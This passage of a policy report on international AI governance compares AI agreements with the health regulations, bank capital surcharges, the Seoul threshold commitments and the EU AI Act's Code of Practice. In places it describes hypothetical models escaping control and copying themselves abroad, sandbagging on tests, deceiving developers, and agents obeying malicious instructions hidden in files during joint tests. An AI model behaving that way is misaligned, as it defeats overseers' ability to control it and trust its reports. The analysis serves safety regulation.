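After COVID-19, critics complained that many states had not complied with the regulations. Member states adopted amendments in June 2024, which took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025. These create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. They also set up a mechanism to find money for poorer countries' core capacities, and a committee of all the parties to oversee implementation. The committee must be "non-punitive", so it offers help to states that neglect their duties but cannot penalise them.

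An amendment binds every party that does not reject it within ten months, so wide membership is easy to achieve. An unwilling government can also opt out easily, as the United States did on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), announced the decision. In their joint statement, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the changes risked undermining America's right to make its own health policy. 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* quotes them and reports that Italy also rejected the amendments.

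The health department also claimed that WHO would gain the power to order lockdowns. Experts quoted in FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called this "entirely untrue". The regulations define WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice", and a British health minister told Parliament the same in July 2025 (Dalton, in *International Health Regulations amendments*).

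The American government treated the amendments as a threat to sovereignty, even though they let each state decide its own response and contained no penalties. This suggests that a light agreement on AI could also be controversial, because politicians can allege a loss of control even when careful drafting has prevented one.

### How the bank rules choose and charge a bank

The United States remains in the second regime, for large banks. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the leading economies, introduced it in November 2011, three years after governments had spent public money to save failing banks. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) explains that the regime was meant to address both the damage a large bank's failure would do and moral hazard, the tendency of a bank to take bigger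 risks if it expects a rescue.

Each year the FSB lists the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. The Basel Committee, a body of bank supervisors, supplies the scoring method, which has five equally weighted parts:

- size
- interconnectedness, or how much the bank lends to and borrows from other financial firms
- substitutability, or how hard it would be for others to take over services such as payments
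- complexity
- cross-border business

Thirteen indicators feed into the five parts. For each indicator, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 1% of the total gets 100 points. They combine the indicators into a score for each part, then average the five to get the final score. Supervisors can also apply judgement where the figures are misleading. The score puts the bank in one of five buckets. Each bucket has its own surcharge, which is extra capital the bank must hold, set as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets.

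| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2% | 5, including HSBC and ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | 7, including Barclays and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1% | 16, including Deutsche Bank |

Suppose an invented bank called Northgate has €3 trillion of the sample's €100 trillion in total exposures. That is 3%, so it gets 300 points for size. Say it also gets 260 for interconnectedness, 140 for substitutability, 240 for complexity and 260 for cross-border business. The five scores average 240, which puts Northgate in bucket 2. If its risk-weighted assets are €800 billion, it needs 1.5% of that, or €12 billion, in capital on top of what an ordinary bank must hold. Capital here means money from shareholders and past profits, which can absorb losses without the bank defaulting on anyone.

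If Northgate then gave up enough complicated trading to lower its complexity score to 180, its average would fall to 228. It would drop into bucket 1 and need only €8 billion in extra capital. The rules allow complicated trading, but doing more of it can increase the capital a bank must hold.

Banks can move between buckets. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas went up a bucket in November 2026 and the Japanese bank MUFG went down one, and that complexity had the largest influence on the changes in scores. The Basel Committee publishes the sample totals and each bank's indicators, as it announced for the 2025 assessment (Basel Committee, 2025), so outsiders can check the score calculations.

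Five of the 29 banks belong to the Chinese state, and Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) reports that all five stayed in the same buckets in 2026 as in 2025. The largest, ICBC, moved from bucket 2 to bucket 3 in 2025, raising its surcharge from 1.5% to 2%, according to S&P Global (2025). So China and the United States have both accepted a formula that imposes costs on their own largest banks. Both have a clear interest in doing so, because large banks borrow from one another across borders, and a bank that foreign regulators distrust would find that harder.

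### Peer review, failure plans and Credit Suisse

Neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee can make law. Each country writes the standards into its own rules, and teams of supervisors from other countries then compare those rules with the agreed text and publish a grade. In 2014 one such team rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU paid no fine, but it had to defend its choices in public to the regulators its banks deal with. This pressure is milder than a sanction but stronger than any the health regulations apply.

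The listed banks must also write plans for their own failure, called living wills. Authorities from a bank's home country and the other countries where it matters most meet regularly and agree in advance who would do what if it failed. In the standard plan, the home authority takes control of the bank over a weekend, wipes out the shareholders and turns some of the bank's debt into new shares. The bank can then open on Monday with its losses covered and without taxpayers' money. To make this possible, listed banks must issue enough debt that can absorb losses.

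In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had such a plan for Credit Suisse, a listed bank that was losing its customers' confidence. Instead of using it, they arranged a takeover by the rival bank UBS, backed by public money. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said there was little choice and that Switzerland did not want to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

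FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) calls that spring the framework's first real test on a larger scale. The FSB's review concluded that the framework was sound and had given the Swiss "an executable alternative" (quoted in Investment Executive) to the takeover. That verdict is generous, because the FSB was judging its own design and nobody can know whether an untried alternative would have worked. The case does show that a government may avoid using a detailed plan, agreed over many years, if no other government has used it before. The plan may still have been worth having, since officials who know they have a second option can bargain harder over the first.

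The FSB also found gaps. A failing bank needs a temporary public source of cash while the authorities restructure it, and it needs to have practised drawing on it. In the same weeks, three American banks that had never been on the list also failed, starting with Silicon Valley Bank. Together with Credit Suisse, they had assets of over $1 trillion, according to BIS's *Lessons from the 2023 banking turmoil* (2026). The American failures showed that banks outside the list can also endanger the system, so FSB (2023) wanted regulators to consider applying failure planning to more banks.

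### What an AI agreement could borrow

The reporting trigger in Annex 2 is probably the most useful part to copy. An AI version could have a short list of events that a state must always report, such as the theft of a covered model's weights. For any other event, the state could answer four questions. Could the event cause grave harm? Is the model's behaviour new or unexplained? Has it reached systems in another country, or could it? Does the operator need outside help to stop it? The state would have to report the event if the answer to any two was yes.

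In the earlier example, a model copies itself to servers abroad and then does very little. The answers to the second and third questions are yes, so officials would report the incident without first settling how bad it was. This approach produces many false alarms. Health officials accept them because a notification only means that an event *may* be an emergency, and WHO decides later whether it is one. The wording would still need testing on past incidents, because Gomez and colleagues found that escalation criteria can easily miss them.

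The Ebola epidemic suggests that a reporting deadline achieves little if nobody notices the event, so the minimum safeguards for AI should include the equivalent of local surveillance: logs of what models do, and people at developers and data centres who look for anything odd. Many states will not have those people. A rule like the WHO's on outside reports would help, because the first to notice an escaped model may well be the victim or a cloud company, not the developer. A central office with the right to ask a government whether a model came from its territory, and to get an answer within a day, would cost very little.

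Protecting those who report is harder. If a country admits to losing control of a model, other countries may shut its developers out of their markets, just as Uganda lost travellers. But an AI agreement can't simply copy WHO's advice against restrictions. WHO thinks closing a border does little against Ebola, whereas blocking a dangerous model may be the right response. The parties could instead agree that any restrictions after a report will apply only to the model in question, not to everything its developer or country sells. They could also promise confidentiality for reports of near misses.

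An agreement could adopt the graduated steps used for banks. A compute threshold on its own resembles a bank list based on size alone, and it would apply every obligation to a model just above 10²⁶ FLOP and none to a model just below it. A score could also count what the model can do, how many other systems depend on it and how much it does without human approval. Safeguards would then become stricter from one bucket to the next. The bank score measures a bank's share of a total, so no score would change if every bank in the sample doubled in size and complexity. That is tolerable for banks, which change slowly. But a relative score would not register a change if all frontier models became twice as dangerous in a year, so an AI score would need a fixed baseline, for the same reason as the Compact's capability condition.

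The Credit Suisse case suggests that governments may avoid using an agreed response plan in a crisis. Suppose states agree that a government will order a data centre to shut down if a model there escapes control. The first government to face that decision will have an untried procedure, and hospitals and companies that depend on the same machines, so it will look for a way to avoid going first. Regular joint exercises, including real shutdowns of small systems, might make governments less afraid to use the plan.

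### Where the analogies fail

Regulators can set a bank's capital by looking at how much banks lost in earlier crises, and epidemiologists can similarly draw on earlier outbreaks. At the start of the 2026 outbreak, Cullinan reported that Bundibugyo disease kills 30 to 50% of the people who catch it, and by December 49.5% of confirmed patients had died. Extreme AI harms have no such record. Nobody knows how often a model with a given test score will escape, or how many people would die if it did, and nobody derived the 10²⁶ FLOP figure from past damage. Negotiators therefore have to choose thresholds by judgement, and a state that dislikes one can object that there is no evidence for it. A shared record of near misses would slowly provide some evidence, although it may not reveal much about the worst cases.

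Capital also covers a bank's losses whatever their cause, so regulators need not predict whether the next crisis will begin with mortgages or with a rogue trader. No AI safeguard works across all dangers in this way. A filter that stops a model from helping with pathogens does not stop it from helping with cyberattacks or evading its operators. Minimum safeguards for AI will therefore have to be written separately for each danger, and they will not cover dangers that nobody foresaw.

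A bank also has a licence and a head office, so its supervisor can take it over and know that no copy of it is still trading elsewhere. Frontier AI is still fairly easy to locate because it needs large data centres, but Stauffacher warns that capable models are moving on to smaller devices, which rules based on large infrastructure will not cover.

The most serious difference is that AI has military uses. Countries do compete over bank capital, since a bank with a lower requirement can lend more cheaply, and peer review exists partly to stop governments from being lenient with their own banks. But governments do not fear losing a war because a rival's banks hold less capital, and none gains from an epidemic at home. A model that can break into any network is both a danger and a weapon, so a state may want its rivals to be careful while it presses ahead. Stauffacher concedes that his scheme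 assumes AI infrastructure will stay civilian. That assumption already looks weak. In June 2026, attackers struck large data centres in the Gulf on the grounds that the machines supported an enemy's military operations, and the outages spread to banks and transport in countries that were not at war.

Rivalry between states also makes them less willing to share information. Banks let the Basel Committee publish their indicators because a competitor can do little with them, but a detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help another state to attack. A state would be even more reluctant to share if the model belonged to its armed forces. The health regulations partly address this problem. Article 7 requires a state to share what it knows about an unexpected outbreak "irrespective of origin or source", so the duty applies even if the germ came from one of its own military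 laboratories. An AI agreement could likewise require a state to warn others of an incident regardless of where the model came from, and let it tell its neighbours what to look for on their networks without saying who built the model.

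## The Seoul promise of common risk thresholds

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out how much risk from a frontier model is too much. Six months earlier, at the previous summit in Bletchley Park, the EU and 28 governments, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI that set no limits. China also joined the discussions in Seoul, but it is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

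### What ministers and companies promised

Britain announced that the countries would develop "shared risk thresholds", and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* called them "red lines". The ministers' wording in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is weaker. They planned to "identify thresholds" at which a model's risks "would be severe" without appropriate safeguards, and had "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in Paris. They did not say that every country would use the same thresholds, or specify what a government would do about a model that crossed one.

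The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not list cyberattacks.

A day earlier, 16 companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The details were due before the Paris summit. The companies accepted a consequence for exceeding the thresholds, which the governments had left out, but each company chose its own thresholds.

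Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Tiers* that many leading developers did publish frameworks. But the companies' approaches differ, and some are incompatible, which makes it hard to compare them or judge the total risk the industry is creating.

### How risk, capability and compute thresholds differ

A risk threshold combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For example, a government might forbid any model release that raises the yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000. A capability threshold refers only to what a model can do, such as guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, and a compute threshold only to how much computation was used to train it.

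Compute is the easiest of these to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the frontier at about 10²⁵ FLOP, and a year later the Global Compact proposed a starting point ten times higher. Capability is a better guide, but it leaves out who can use the model and how well society can defend itself. An open-weight model will usually be riskier than an equally capable model that runs behind its developer's filters.

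*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a different use for each type of threshold. Compute thresholds should identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, as they already do in some laws. Capability thresholds should trigger extra safeguards. Risk thresholds should help set the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to settle a release by themselves. This seems right, although it means that the common risk thresholds ministers sought would mostly affect decisions indirectly, through the capability thresholds.

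### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to release a model with strong biology skills. Analysts believe that 20 groups in the world would like to spread a pathogen that could kill 1,000 people. Without the model, each group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. With it, each has a 3 in 100,000 chance. The model adds 2 in 100,000 per group, so the added risk from all of them is

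20 × 0.00002 = 0.0004 a year, or 1 in 2,500.

Multiplying by 1,000 deaths gives 0.4 expected deaths a year.

Other industries have no single standard for whether that risk is too high. Koessler and colleagues cite British limits for transporting dangerous substances, under which a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing 1,000 people is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. The model's added risk is four times the upper limit. If the company adds a filter that removes 90% of the added risk, the figure falls to 4 in 100,000, between the two limits. Regulators commonly allow an activity in this range once the cost of reducing the risk further would far exceed the benefit.

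Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations are much stricter: even a risk of 1 in a billion is unacceptable. The model would exceed that limit 40,000 times over, even with its filter. Two careful governments could therefore agree on the risk estimate and make opposite decisions.

Expected deaths can also be misleading. A 1 in 2.5 million annual chance of killing a million people also works out at 0.4 deaths a year, but few people would consider it the same risk. Regulators therefore usually set several limits, so that the permitted probability falls as the number of deaths rises.

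### Why the numbers are so uncertain

The arithmetic is easy, but every input was invented. Besides the shortage of past incidents, Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody understands well why AI systems fail. They add that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to cause harm.

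In the example, suppose the number of groups could be anywhere from 5 to 80, and the added chance for each could be ten times lower or higher than the analysts think. The added risk is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1.6 in 100. The lowest figure is well within the British upper limit, but the highest is 160 times that limit. A company that wants to release the model has a reason to prefer the low estimates. One remedy is to ask separate outside experts about each step of an attack, such as obtaining the materials or releasing the agent, so that no single assessor controls the result.

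The baseline is also debatable. The example counts only the risk that the model adds, which is usually sensible for dangers that existed before AI. But if a rival has already released a similar model, the new one adds almost nothing, and every company can justify its release by pointing to the others. The total risk can also be much higher than the limit for each company. Ten companies that each stay just below 1 in 10,000 could together add nearly 1 in 1,000.

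Nuclear regulators have managed without a common risk threshold. The United States requires operators to keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and France's limit is ten times stricter, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. International standards leave such details to each country. This precedent gives some support to a light-touch agreement on AI, but a reactor accident does most of its damage near the reactor, while an AI model can do harm anywhere.

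### Paris and New Delhi

The Paris summit of February 2025 was the deadline for both promises. By then the hosts had moved the agenda towards investment, access and sustainability, and Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that discussion of AI's risks was sidelined. The closing text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), set no threshold and, like the earlier summit texts, covered only civilian uses of AI. It is a different document from the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

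China, India and 59 other countries signed, but the United States and Britain refused, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate reason, but Vice-President JD Vance had told the summit he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A British spokesperson at first said only that the country would sign what was in its national interest, and Britain later explained that the text said too little about national security and how global governance would work in practice. The two countries therefore had different motives, and only the United States was clearly rejecting what Seoul had begun.

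The United States did sign the declaration that closed the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China and Britain. That text was voluntary and also set no threshold. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. Of the four summit texts, only the one from Seoul promised thresholds, and China did not sign it. There are no thresholds in the two texts that both the United States and China signed.

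These efforts appear to have produced no common threshold. Four months after Paris, Caputo and colleagues observed that governments were still leaving companies to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Politics explains much of the failure, especially the change of government in Washington. But ministers had also given themselves less than nine months to produce proposals on a question that researchers did not know how to answer.

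### The government institutes and their joint tests

Technical cooperation lasted longer. In November 2024, government bodies that test AI formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission statement* (2024) presents the network as a continuation of the work begun in Seoul. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China or India.

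In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the removal of "safety", a word Britain and the United States had already dropped from the names of their own institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities. The new name fits what the members had been doing, which was to find out whether institutes in different countries could test the same model and get the same result.

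In a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and at first got different results. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that on a set of school maths problems the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams compared code and found that their software extracted answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

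A reading test that included unanswerable questions produced a wider gap, with scores of 82.7 for the Americans, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the British. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. If a treaty had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80, only the American result would have triggered them. A common capability threshold is of little use unless countries also agree how to run the test.

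In 2025 Singapore led a test of two open-weight models' safeguards in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to persuade a model to break its rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of the English results. In some languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

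Agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, did much worse. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in nine languages that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly criminal, and others were innocent but had a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent would read. A large closed model behaved safely on about 46% of tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight one on about 23%. The testers used only 156 tasks for each model in each language and ran each task once, so small differences mean little. Some failures were also technical, since an agent could fail an innocent task without doing anything dangerous. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to know how they would act outside one.

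The testers also checked whether AI models could grade the results. The two automated graders disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This is a problem for countries that hope to rely on one another's certificates. If a Kenyan regulator accepted a foreign certificate based on automated grading, for example, the Kiswahili results would be among the least reliable.

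Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the agent test, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. The institutes that led the tests ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no record of Canada running a model either, so national wealth does not fully explain the difference in roles, and either country may have chosen its role. Still, a state that cannot repeat a test has to rely on another government's account of the result.

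The United States led the pilot with Britain and Singapore but is not listed as a participant in the language or agent tests. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, count only these three published exercises. The only subject tested that is usually on lists of extreme risks is hacking, which a separate British-led part of the agent exercise covered. None of the exercises measured how much AI could help with biological or chemical weapons, one of the two dangers ministers had singled out in Seoul.

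The network completed its first guidance for outside testers in July 2026, about 20 months after the pilot. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to choose a test, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's best performance and record what happened. This addresses the problems the pilot exposed, but governments would still have to decide which results are too dangerous.

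### Standard tiers and scientists' red lines

Caputo and colleagues suggest dividing risk into tiers, such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and deciding in advance which safeguards apply to each. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Developers would classify a model several times, from before training to after release.

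They want numbers wherever possible. Cyberattacks are a good candidate, because agencies already collect reports of them and small AI-assisted attacks will probably come before large ones. The harm from loss of control is much harder to estimate, so risk managers would write representative scenarios and assign partial versions to lower tiers. For instance, a model that copied itself to one outside server might go in a middle tier, and one that could keep itself running indefinitely might go in the top tier. If even scenarios were impossible, the tiers would be based on capabilities alone.

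Tiers look more promising than a single number for a light-touch agreement, because countries could agree on the safeguards for each tier while still disagreeing about probabilities. But a government might place its own companies' models in too low a tier, so the agreement would probably need something like the peer review that bank regulators use.

Scientists from rival countries have found it easier to agree on which abilities and behaviour to forbid. In Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, senior Chinese and Western researchers at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its ability to do any of these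 things. This list is fuller than the ministers' examples, but words such as "undue" and "substantially" still leave the degree undefined.

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 is a research agenda written after a meeting of more than 100 people, including staff of American AI companies and Chinese academics. It divides the work into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use. It argues that even competitors gain from sharing some of this research, as rival aircraft makers do when they exchange safety information. Better ways of measuring risk are a good example. A company or country gives away little by sharing them, and governments need them to produce the thresholds they set out to find in Seoul.

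## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

While the Seoul signatories were looking for common risk thresholds, the European Union put a simpler kind of threshold into law, based on training compute. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, binds all 27 member states and applies special rules to models above that threshold. Most of the Act deals with other matters, such as AI in hiring and medical devices, but its few articles on the most capable models resemble a light-touch agreement that is already in force. They go further than interoperability because the rules are the same in every member state.

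### Which models the law covers

The special rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 51*, covers risks that are specific to "high-impact capabilities" and have a significant impact on the EU market. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The harm can be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through the products other companies build on the model.

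This is a wider category than extreme risk because it includes harm that is reversible or causes no deaths. A model whose advanced abilities damaged privacy across Europe could qualify.

The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the most advanced models, because it is hard to tell in advance which ones will. The 10,000 chips that would need four months to reach the bottom of the Global Compact's band would reach this figure in about 12 days. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, and allows it to argue at the same time that its model is an exception. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that, under guidelines from July 2025, this argument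 must be based on what the model can do. For example, a company that wasted half its compute on a failed training method could show that its model scores far below the leaders. If the Commission is not persuaded, the special rules apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent scientists. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission considers the model's size, training data, compute and types of input and output, among other criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, only if it has new reasons. Better algorithms weaken any compute threshold, and this power is a good response because it prevents developers from escaping the rules just by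 training more efficiently.

The threshold also has the opposite problem, because it now covers models that are no longer near the frontier. The experts who drafted the EU's guidance on safety assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the rules, and warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, observers by April 2026 expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to changing it. The European Commission's *Article 51* still gave the same figure in July 2026, although it empowers the Commission to update the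 figure without a new law. A low threshold reduces safety only indirectly, because officials have less time for the dangerous models if they must also supervise dozens of ordinary ones.

### How a company assesses a model under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not explain in detail how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025, provides that detail. Signing is voluntary. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

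The Code covers systemic risk in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes in an online edition. Every signatory must write a framework that explains how it will manage these risks, and then apply it to each covered model. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, makes the process easier to follow by providing a template for a hypothetical developer.

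The company first identifies the risks. It must always assess four: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. These are almost the same as the Global Compact's four, which is some evidence for Waslekar's claim of convergence. The company must also look for other systemic risks and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

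It then divides each of the four risks into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond the model's current abilities. METR's template has a cyber tier for models that succeed half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to protect the weights from most attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants advanced hacking help, watch for criminal use, and train the model to refuse harmful requests.

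METR's tier for biological and chemical weapons begins where a model would make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. That death toll is far below Chin's threshold for a catastrophe. METR leaves out nuclear weapons because it says no AI model can overcome the difficulty of getting the material.

The company must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market, and lighter tests at set points during development. Testers need the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must draw out its abilities at least as well as a likely attacker could. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests. The Code suggests that at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests, a significant delay for a company trying to release a model quickly.

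Qualified outsiders who are independent of the company, financially and otherwise, must also test the model. A company can skip this step only if the new model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the company must give outside researchers free access, including to a version with few safeguards, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days.

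The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case its tests are wrong or its safeguards fail. Suppose a model solves 44% of the eight-hour hacking problems and the company has chosen a margin of 10 percentage points. The model is within 10 points of METR's 50% line, so the company must treat it as having crossed that line. If the identity checks and monitoring are not ready, the company has to delay or restrict the release, add the safeguards and assess the model again.

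Throughout this process the company must protect the model's weights. The chapter requires defences against insiders and against at least a team of ten professional hackers with several months, up to €1 million and good equipment. Insiders include the model, so the company must run it in a sandbox, a closed environment designed to keep it from copying itself elsewhere. The company must also encrypt the weights and keep a register of every device that holds them. The chapter is less clear about whether the company must prepare for attack by a foreign intelligence service, because it refers only to "other expected threat actors". A company can stop protecting a model once anyone can download a more capable one. A thief would then gain little by stealing it, but at the pace of recent open-weight releases the requirement could lapse within a year.

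Finally, the company sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five random examples from each test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also outlines how the company expects to develop the model over the next six months. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 working days later. The company must normally send an update at least every six months for its most capable models. It must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

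The company does not need permission to release the model. The European system is therefore considerably less strict than the two-key launch system in the Global Compact, under which an independent overseer could refuse a release. The AI Office may receive a worrying report on the day the model reaches the public, and a later order to withdraw the model would be useless if its weights were already available for download.

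### Who signed

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code of practice, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral, according to Kroet (2025). The European Commission's list of signatories also includes Anthropic. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that companies that signed could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

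Meta refused to sign the Code, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supported AI safety but criticised the rest of the Code, which covers transparency and copyright, for "overreach". TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

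xAI's choice is encouraging for a light-touch agreement, because the company accepted rules on extreme risks while rejecting the broader ones that came with them. Meta's refusal shows that a narrower text would not win over everyone. The Act still applies to any covered model that either company puts on the EU market, so a company that refuses must still comply but has to prove it in another way.

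### What the Commission has enforced

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. Developers therefore cannot seek out the most lenient of 27 national regulators.

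The Commission has strong formal powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the source code, the weights and access to the machines that run the model. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence that the company broke the law. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or accept a company's promise to reduce a risk and make that promise binding.

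So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, announced in October 2026 that enforcement had begun with requests about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received such requests after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies but was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Even this is an advance on the period before August, when access to a model depended on its developer's goodwill. Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, for example, but the agency could not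 have required it to do so.

A shortage of staff could limit how the Commission uses its powers. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the office had 140 staff in 2026, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The people who drafted the Safety and Security chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. They also found that nobody at the office was assigned to track new developments at the frontier, because urgent deadlines took up everyone's time.

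### Objections to the rules

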